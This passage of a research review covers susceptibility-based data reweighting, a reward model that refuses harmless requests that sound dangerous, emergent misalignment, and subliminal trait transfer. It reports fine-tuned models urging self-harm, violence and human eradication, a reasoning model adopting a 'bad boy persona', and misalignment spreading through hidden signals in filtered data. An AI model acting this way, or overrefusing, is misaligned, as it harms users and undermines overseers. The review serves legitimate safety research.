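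The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads shared it, and it separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it was more informative about individual heads. It gave one sign to the two induction heads and the three first-layer heads that work with them, and the opposite sign to the other eleven. Earlier ablations had identified the same five heads. In the data, the second component contrasted word endings with repeated pairs of tokens that rarely occur together. The same grouping of heads appeared in all four training runs examined.

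Such an exact match is unlikely to be luck, and the analysis used no labels for the heads. But the researchers already knew the circuit, and they might not have recognised an unfamiliar one in a component that explains so little of the variation. The third component only partly matched heads involved in closing brackets.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues looked for structure that nobody had specified in advance. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context across all the attention heads of Pythia-14M, which gave each token a list of responses, one per head. They then linked tokens with similar lists in a graph and searched for clusters with many links inside and few leading out.

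The researchers found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same symbol. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication falls in different clusters from one that marks italics in Markdown, and the opening bracket in $f(x)$ is separate from one in a multiple-choice list. Other clusters group different tokens that do the same job, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the clusters, and people reviewed the labels. The researchers examined a random sample of 30 clusters and judged that, in most of these clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

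Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M, because they had none for the smaller model. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on that cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on other clusters' tokens. By this test, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match. The missing matches are hard to interpret, because the two models differ and because each token can belong to only one cluster but can activate several SAE features.

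To check larger models, the researchers rebuilt the graph with susceptibilities from Pythia models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured the conductance of each original cluster, which is roughly the share of its links that lead outside it. Conductance was well below 1 in every model, but about 1 for random sets of tokens. However, many clusters contain occurrences of just one token, such as the full stop, which might stay together in any reasonable representation. Comparing those clusters with random sets of full stops would have been a harder test. When the researchers searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier in larger models, or that larger models respond to more patterns, so their clusters are less distinct.

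### Running the calculation backwards

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will alter a model's internals, one can also ask which change in the data would produce a desired alteration. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, gave this inverse problem its name. Let $dh$ list the changes in the amounts of different kinds of data, and $d\mu$ the resulting changes in the averaged observables, which serve as coordinates for the model's internal structure. Ignoring constant factors,

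$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh_{\text{opt}}=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi$ is now the whole table of susceptibilities and $\chi^\dagger$ is its pseudo-inverse. When several changes in the data would reach the target, the pseudo-inverse picks the smallest.

Suppose that adding one unit of code to the training data raises an internal coordinate by 2, and adding one unit of legal text raises it by 1. To raise the coordinate by 1, the added amounts of code $a$ and legal text $b$ must satisfy $2a+b=1$. Adding 0.5 units of code alone would do this, but the change with the smallest Euclidean length is $(a,b)=(0.4,\,0.2)$, whose length is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.2^2}\approx0.45$. This change uses more code than legal text because code has the stronger effect.

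Suppose that a second coordinate responds to both sources with strength 1 and must stay fixed. The first solution would raise it by 0.6. Keeping it fixed requires $a+b=0$, and the only solution is $(1,-1)$, which means more code and less legal text. Its length is 1.41, over three times that of the first solution, because the effects of the two changes on the first coordinate now partly cancel.

The closer two coordinates are to responding in the same proportions, the larger the change needed to separate them. If the second coordinate's strengths were $(1,\,0.6)$ instead of $(1,\,1)$, the answer would be $(3,-5)$. A modest error in a measured susceptibility can therefore produce a very different recipe. Some mathematical corrections make the inverse more stable, but the largest experiment so far did not use them.

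### Strengthening a circuit and choosing an algorithm

Wang and Murfet first tested patterning on induction heads in the 3-million-parameter model. They took the second principal component as the target and used each token's score on it to set that token's weight in the training loss. They gave tokens that scored strongly as repeated pairs a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each weight.

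Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at weight 0, and they formed earlier and became stronger at weights 2 and 4. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas models with weight 4 often had three. At weight 0, the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed. The models with the normal weight were best at predicting ordinary text.

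This is good evidence that the component identifies data that matter for the circuit, but weaker evidence for the calculation, because the formula supplied the direction of the change while the researchers chose the weights by hand. Şahin and colleagues also suppressed most induction heads by leaving repeated pairs out of the loss, and needed only a simple rule to find those pairs.

In the second experiment, small transformers learn to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model can therefore score perfectly on the training data by checking the nesting or merely by counting the brackets. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which method it uses, because it accepts them only if it is counting.

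According to the theory behind the method, when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. They compared susceptibilities in models that had learned each algorithm and found two recognisable types of string. "Almost nested" strings are correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, and should make nesting more complex to implement. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and for most of their length more brackets have been closed than opened. These strings should make counting more complex to implement.

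The researchers added strings of each type to the training data and trained 100 models on each version. Both algorithms reject strings of both types, so the added strings don't distinguish between them.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the models in the predicted direction, and with the "almost nested" strings all 100 models learned to count. But only one change worked for the predicted reason, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC of counting, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of nesting fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the data change was too large for a first-order estimate.

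### A reward model that prefers long answers

The largest test used a reward model, which scores answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce this bias in a reward model they built by training Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

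The researchers used RM-Bench, a test that asks a reward model to choose between a better and a worse answer. The better answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy split, the worse answer is in the Hard split, and the two have matching styles in the Normal split. The observables were the losses on these three splits. The target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard and Normal, and the researchers used it to calculate a weight for every training pair. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 5% of pairs with a negative weight, then trained the model again with five random seeds. A second version set separate targets for each subject, fifteen in all.

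| Accuracy (%) | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Easy, harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate test | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the loss on Easy almost exactly offset the gain on Hard. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but style explained fewer of them. In ordinary chat the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared, but on code hardly anything changed. Giving less weight to pairs with a longer preferred answer worked much worse, so the method did more than favour short answers.

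The fourth row shows a serious side effect, a 44-point drop on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The right response to such a request is a full answer, and the wrong one is often a short refusal. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs of this form, whose average weight had fallen to 0.27. When they reset those weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank to 13 points and the gain on Hard remained. A developer could make this kind of repair because each weight belongs to a pair that a person can read.

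The same weights also raised accuracy on Hard in other models without being recalculated, by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. The test is not fully independent, since the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

This experiment measured losses on test questions, so it connects data with behaviour. Unlike the induction experiment, it did not target any head or circuit. The reweighting may have changed how the model represents length, but the experiment did not test for this.

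### From nearby models to real training

A susceptibility is a slope at the original data. In the one-parameter model, suppose the observable is the rise in the original loss, $\frac12w^2$, the kind of quantity Baker and colleagues measured for a head. Its average rises by $\frac12h^2$ as new data replace the old, so the slope at $h=0$ is zero. A researcher would conclude from this slope that the new data have no effect, although replacing all the old data would raise the observable's average by 0.5.

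Useful changes to training data are rarely tiny. In the reward model experiment, the requested shifts in loss were about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues accept that for shifts this large, the theory gives only a direction. They tuned the size by trial and error and call the method's success at this size an empirical finding.

Sampling also introduces errors. SGLD with a fixed step size is biased, successive samples are correlated, and researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how SGLD's settings affect the results. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the estimates came from four random walks with 100 samples each.

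Even perfect samples would describe only the posterior around a finished model, whereas patterning trains a new model with ordinary gradient descent. The small transformers restarted from random parameters, and the reward model from Gemma 2 9B. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that they assume training finds the solutions that the posterior favours. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, makes the related objection that a susceptibility averages over nearby models and does not measure what happens when training continues. Susceptibility studies therefore do not compare the differences between checkpoints with the variation between repeated continuations of the same checkpoint. Truong made this comparison for a brief change to an optimiser setting in a small transformer learning modular addition. The response after 500 steps was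 highly reproducible, so the comparison is feasible, but nobody has yet made it for susceptibilities. The retraining experiments remain the best evidence that the calculation predicts anything about training.

Retraining a small model often takes less compute than the calculation. Wang and Murfet estimate that the susceptibilities for their induction experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Measuring every head separately cost Baker and colleagues about $5,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, and the reward model took about 2,000 GPU-hours. For larger models, the calculation should take less compute relative to training, because the compute needed to train a model well grows roughly with the square of its size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components grows in proportion to its size. Reusing weights from a smaller model would also help.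 So far, patterning has targeted internal components only in the 3-million-parameter model.

It is also uncertain whether the measured structure governs behaviour. Baker and colleagues found that a head's susceptibility to a token correlated very little with how much ablating the head changed the loss on that token. They took this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that a strong response is poor evidence that the model needs the head to predict that token. The second principal component is more credible because ablations had already identified the same heads, but most of the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M have no such support. To show that one of them reflects a working mechanism, a researcher would have to find the heads that respond most distinctively to it, ablate them, and check that predictions worsen more on that cluster than on others.

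## Why does narrow fine-tuning cause broad misbehaviour?

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning on bad examples. Researchers have traced more of the steps from training data to internal mechanisms to behaviour here than in other cases. They have changed the examples, found features that control the behaviour in ordinary chat models, searched for the kinds of web text that activate those features, and blocked a related part of the activations during training.

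Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

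In the most informative control, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a security class. Models trained on this data showed little broad misalignment. Since the code was the same, the misalignment apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant. Giving someone insecure code is helpful if they are a teacher who asked for it, but careless or malicious if they want working software.

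Most later studies use Betley and colleagues' test. The model answers a few open-ended questions several times, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

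### Characters learned in pretraining

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model already represents. To predict web text, a model has to predict the writing of villains, cheats and sarcastic reviewers as well as helpful experts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) proposes that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, because this lowers the loss. These characters also behave badly on other subjects, so the misbehaviour spreads.

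A simplified model shows how this could account for the security-class control. Suppose the model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ comes from a mixture of characters $c$ with weights $\pi_c$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c \pi_c\,p(y\mid x,c),\qquad \pi_c=\frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

Differentiating the log-probability of a training answer gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial a_c}=p(c\mid x,y)-\pi_c.$$

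Training therefore raises a character's weight if that character is more likely than the mixture as a whole to give the answer. Suppose a malicious character has a weight of 1% and writes insecure code half the time, while the helpful character does so 5% of the time. Given insecure code, the probability that the malicious character wrote it is 9.2%, so the derivative is about 0.08 and the character's weight rises. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters are equally likely to supply it, so the probability stays at 1% and the derivative is zero.

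In this model the weights are the same for every prompt, so training on code also changes answers about money or politics. If a language model has anything like these weights, they would depend on the prompt.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They trained the SAE on activations from pretraining text because they expected the important features to have formed in pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose on 44 test prompts. They steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

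They called the strongest feature the "toxic persona". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work, shows passages that activate it, including one in which a Second World War pilot jokes about shooting at crowds and another from fan fiction featuring a schemer. In chat data, the feature was most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

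The toxic persona feature also became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning answers were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared when bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. After further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned model gave almost no misaligned answers. Such quick recovery would be surprising if the first round of fine-tuning had destroyed the helpful assistant instead of weakening it.

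Language models were told to write the bad answers in these datasets, so the wording might have conveyed more than the mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, using an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers. This also produced broad misalignment, even though a reward contains far less information than a written answer. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

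### Persona features in four open models

GPT-4o's parameters and training data are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the internal measurements. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with published SAEs and tested several links in turn. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and trained a matching version on good answers from the same field. Misalignment rates were between 17% and 35% after training on the harmful answers and below 0.5% after training on the good ones.

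For each feature $i$, they compared its average activity in the two versions on the 44 test prompts:

$$\Delta_i=\bar a_i^{\text{misaligned}}-\bar a_i^{\text{aligned}}.$$

Comparing two fine-tuned models removes changes that any medical or legal training would cause. Most of the features that shifted the most had no obvious connection with alignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. The rest changed in similar ways in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

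The researchers then chose 25 to 39 features per model by reading the features' labels, and used them to steer the well-behaved versions. The table includes steering results only if at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
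| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The fine-tuning column uses the highest rate that Vetter and colleagues report for any of the three fields. Their summary gives lower maxima for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%), which would put steering slightly ahead in Llama. With either set of figures, steering one feature caused about as much misalignment as fine-tuning in three of the four models. The 62% rate came from steering at a strength the experimenters chose, so it does not show that fine-tuning works mainly through this feature.

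The size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect when steered, so ranking features by shift does little more than supply a list of candidates. A large shift may be only a by-product of the new behaviour. However, the comparison covered only features with large shifts, which makes a correlation harder to find. Choosing features by label worked better. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same list, and their best rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen by label. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes another way to choose features, which compares misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompt and estimates how much each feature contributed to the difference.

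Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting one feature brought Gemma 2's misalignment rate close to 1% in all three fields. Yet the features that best caused misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it when subtracted. As with refusal directions, the features sufficient to cause the behaviour were not always necessary for it. Restoring a suppressed feature often reduced misalignment just as well. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut the rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar result, but also finds that suppressing such features in the original model often had only a limited effect on misalignment. Losing these features may therefore be part of the mechanism without being enough to produce villainous answers.

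### From features to web documents and back

If these features existed before fine-tuning, some earlier training text presumably produced them. The models' pretraining data are not public, so Vetter and colleagues took one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, from an open corpus and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had caused misalignment.

The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic or mocking texts on many subjects. Many came from blogs, opinion pages and fan sites. This search finds text that activates a feature, which may not be the text that created it. For example, a feature for villains would respond to a villain story that played no part in training. The search results therefore support only a guess about where the features came from.

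The researchers next fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents they had found for each feature, and the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. To test behaviour, they filtered the top 50,000 documents for each of three features. They then had a model write a suitable user prompt for each remaining document and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs. In one version of the training data, the assistant's answer was the human-written document with web clutter removed. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by the document.

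The human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The synthetic pairs caused more misalignment. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones 9.6% of the time. Gemma 2, trained on pairs derived from Gemma 3's feature, gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time and incoherent ones 5% of the time. These misalignment rates are well below the 17% to 35% that the original harmful advice produced.

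Vetter and colleagues tested whether the rewriting was responsible by also training models on synthetic pairs based on randomly chosen documents. At the highest learning rate, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 4.0% with random documents and 10.4% with the selected ones. For Gemma 2, the rates were 3.8% and 6.3%. Across models and learning rates, the selected documents multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 2.3. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content contributed more to the effect than the rewriting did, but in these comparisons that holds only for Gemma 3. For Gemma 2, the rate with random documents was already 60% of the rate with selected ones.

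It is unclear why the human text failed. Its format may be the reason, since web documents are not written as answers to a user, and a villain's speech in a story is little evidence of how the assistant speaks. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers do this efficiently. But synthetic answers also have a model's phrasing, which could explain the difference instead. Separating the two explanations would require harmful advice written by people in the usual question-and-answer form. Wang and colleagues had also found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

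The link between pretraining data and features has the weakest evidence in this explanation. To test it, researchers would need to add or remove villain stories during pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI, and check whether the features and the misalignment after fine-tuning change.

### Blocking the route during training

Nadaf held the suspected mediator constant during fine-tuning. Nadaf first located it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning, by running the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Repeating this over many responses gave four main directions for each of four fields, including code and medicine.

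The directions for different fields overlapped heavily, with an average score of 0.51, where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008. About 82% of the shared subspace lay outside a subspace that Nadaf built in the same way for writing style.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this persona subspace from the activations on every forward pass. The method extends the projection that Arditi and colleagues used, which removed a single refusal direction, to several directions. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace's direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

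This is stronger evidence of mediation than steering a finished model, which may change the answers by a route that the model does not normally use. Nadaf's experiment estimates how much effect the data have when that direction is unavailable:

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid do(D=d_1),do(M=0)]-\mathbb E[Y\mid do(D=d_0),do(M=0)],$$

where $Y$ is the misalignment rate, $D$ the fine-tuning data and $M$ the activity in the subspace. The estimate was about zero, compared with 27.7 percentage points when the subspace was free to change. The optimiser had the whole run in which to find another route to broad misalignment and did not find one. Nadaf had also fixed the subspace before training the misaligned model, so the choice could not depend on what happened to work in that model.

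Removing the same subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace may be needed for the disposition to form, while other parts of the model help express it later. Or removing the subspace after fine-tuning may simply be a weaker intervention.

Applying the projection to the gradients of the matrices that write to the residual stream had no effect, with a rate of 26.6% against 26.7% without it. A little algebra suggests why. Let $v$ be a direction in the subspace, $W$ one of these matrices and $a$ its input. The projection ensures that $v^\top\Delta W=0$, but after training the output along $v$ is

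$$v^\top(W+\Delta W)(a+\Delta a)=v^\top Wa+v^\top W\Delta a.$$

The matrix could already write along $v$, so even when gradients are blocked, a change in its input can still make that direction more active. Blocking activations prevents this.

A serious weakness of the experiment is that the model with the blocked subspace also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving bad advice in the trained field fell from 0.90 to zero, so it had no narrow misbehaviour to generalise to other subjects. Part of this fall was automatic, because Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment score. The projection also did not block all learning, since a model trained on good advice still learned to give it. But the experiment cannot show whether the subspace links narrow misbehaviour to broad misbehaviour or supports a general ability to represent bad characters.

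It also used only one model, and the random subspace carried a different share of the activations from the persona subspace. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that the same operation reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes. However, when they steered away from a persona direction during training instead of removing it, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Training can offset a fixed shift in the activations by moving them further in the opposite direction.

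### Other explanations

Nadaf contrasts the persona account with one in which broad misbehaviour is a by-product of optimisation, because directions that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. Gradients at the first training step partly supported both accounts. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared push. Even harmless chat data pushed in that direction. After 375 steps, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned in the models trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% in those trained on the educational version. The earlier finding that models stay aligned when the insecure code is requested for a security class therefore did not hold for this model, which weakens that finding as general evidence for the persona account.

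The effect could also spread through the geometry of the model's features. Minegishi and colleagues (2026), as described by Vetter and colleagues, propose that harmful behaviour is more likely to emerge when the features in the fine-tuning data lie close to toxic features. If two unit-length feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activations by one unit along the first also moves them by 0.3 along the second. Fine-tuning could then increase toxic behaviour even if the model represents nothing about who would write the training answers.

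In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a related measure of distance between prompts and training data: one minus the cosine similarity between a test prompt's activations in the original model and the average activations for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, more distant prompts produced less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation used averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer.

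When Li and colleagues told the original models to act evil, they found no consistent relation between this distance and how harmful the answers were. They take this as evidence against a general switch to an evil persona. They also found that no single misalignment direction works for all datasets. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with a single character that takes over everywhere, but they are compatible with characters whose weights depend on the prompt and rise most on prompts like the training data.

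Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at either end of the scale, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Answers also became less consistent when the model answered the same question repeatedly as the same character.

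To look for an internal counterpart, they recorded activations for 1,000 character descriptions in versions of Qwen3-235B and calculated

$$\text{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. This number is $n$ if the variation is spread evenly over $n$ directions, and it does not change if every character shifts in the same way. In the final layer, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and secure code accounted for only about a third of that fall. Averaged over all layers, however, the two fine-tuned models differed by only half a percentage point. Costa and Vicente did not intervene on the activations, and much of the loss of consistency occurred with harmless data too. Collapse may accompany the strengthening of bad characters, but the evidence that it causes misalignment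 is thin.

A fourth account concerns false answers that contain nothing harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. As the mathematical answers went from slightly wrong to absurd, misalignment rose from 4% to over 60%. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between what the model outputs and what it still represents as true.

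Absurd answers differ from slightly wrong ones in many ways, so a second experiment with 12 false facts is more informative. The researchers trained the model to assert each false fact, then used a truthfulness probe to measure how strongly its activations still favoured the true version. This measure correlated with misalignment at 0.96. They also wrote training data describing a coherent world in which each false fact was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, these data caused less misalignment than data from a model told to assert the fact and never admit it was false.

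This could be a special case of the persona account, since an honest character would give answers it believed, while an answer the model represents as false suggests a dishonest one. Persona vectors, which some researchers use to screen training data, did not distinguish the two versions, so they did not reveal any such difference between characters. The probe is also only a measurement, so it cannot show whether the conflict itself causes the misalignment. Changing the representation of truth directly during training, while keeping the text fixed, would test this.

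### How reliable are the rates?

All these explanations depend on the measured rate of misalignment. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and threshold rules and obtained rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. The threshold rule can matter this much partly because judges give certain scores more often than others. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score near the threshold.

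Gupta and colleagues also argue that many studies use too few questions, often fewer than ten and at most about fifty, and do too little to rule out a general loss of ability. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but unusual datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic tastes and the other about excrement. By their measure, 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. They recommend subtracting a baseline of this kind before attributing a result to a particular mechanism. The correction matters most for small effects, such as those of Vetter and colleagues' synthetic pairs, and the need for it makes the random-document control essential.

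Vetter and colleagues accept the criticism in part but defend the judge. They cite Afonin and colleagues (2026), who used the same scoring method and found that it agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.68 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect. This is a fair reply to the worry that the judge's scores are arbitrary, but it does not address the small number of questions or the baseline from harmless data.

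Domingues and colleagues, who include several of Gupta's co-authors, built a larger test, with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They used it to test eight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets, and compared each fine-tuned model with its original version. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. Matched harmless datasets had almost no effect. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate of misbehaviour on the standard eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change on the larger test, so it measures the overall size of the effect fairly well.

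The standard rate is much worse at showing which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that in GPT-4o the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could produce those errors. A feature that mediates one kind of misbehaviour may therefore have little effect on another, and researchers cannot detect this from the combined rate alone.

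Models also differed greatly in how easily they became misaligned. The average change was only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.08 for Gemma 4 31B, and 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B, which also lost some general ability. Qwen's architecture may explain its small change, because the parameters added by LoRA fine-tuning reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Fine-tuning all of its parameters would show whether the model is resistant or whether LoRA hardly changed the parts that matter.

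## How can data pass on a trait that their text does not show?

In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a love of owls, writes unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher trains on this text and acquires the trait. Even an expert who read the text would find nothing wrong with it, whereas an expert could find the bad medical advice or the security holes in the data that cause emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025, and their study appeared in Nature in April 2026.

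Developers have a similar problem with ordinary distillation, in which they train a student model on another model's answers. The student can inherit unwanted traits even after filters have removed every visible example of them. The causes seem to be different, though, because this happens between models that do not share a starting point.

### Lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the original design closely. They told the teacher in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the teacher's system prompt, and then asked it 50 questions about its preferences,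 100 times each.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students in Cloud and colleagues' experiments named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code. When the teacher was misaligned, students trained on its filtered numbers became misaligned too.

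Graphcore Research's summary of the work, *Subliminal Learning*, reports that training on arbitrary number lists did not have this effect. The preference also did not transfer reliably when the teacher and student had different base models or different starting values. This is evidence against a hidden code in the numbers. If some numbers meant "owl" to language models in general, other models should have learned the preference too.

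Fine-tuning on numbers can also change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher, and a researcher who tries many animals may report only the ones that worked. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* proposes a test that separates such drift from real transfer. For example, a researcher trains five students, each on number lists from a teacher with a different favourite animal, and measures each student's preference for all five animals. Real transfer would raise each student's preference mainly for its own teacher's animal, whereas general drift would raise the preference for the same animal, such as cats, in all the students.

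### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this dependence. In outline, the teacher and student both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait in one small gradient step:

$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\epsilon u,\qquad u=-\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0),$$

where $L_{\text{trait}}$ is low for a model that has the trait. On an unrelated prompt, this step changes the teacher's outputs by about $\epsilon Ju$, where $J$ describes how the outputs on that prompt change with the parameters. The student then takes one step, with learning rate $\eta$, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If squared error measures the difference, the student's parameters and trait loss change by

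$$\Delta\theta_S=\eta\epsilon\,J^\top Ju,\qquad \Delta L_{\text{trait}}\approx-u^\top\Delta\theta_S=-\eta\epsilon\,\|Ju\|^2\le 0.$$

To first order, imitating the teacher on any subject can't move the student away from the trait, and usually moves it closer.

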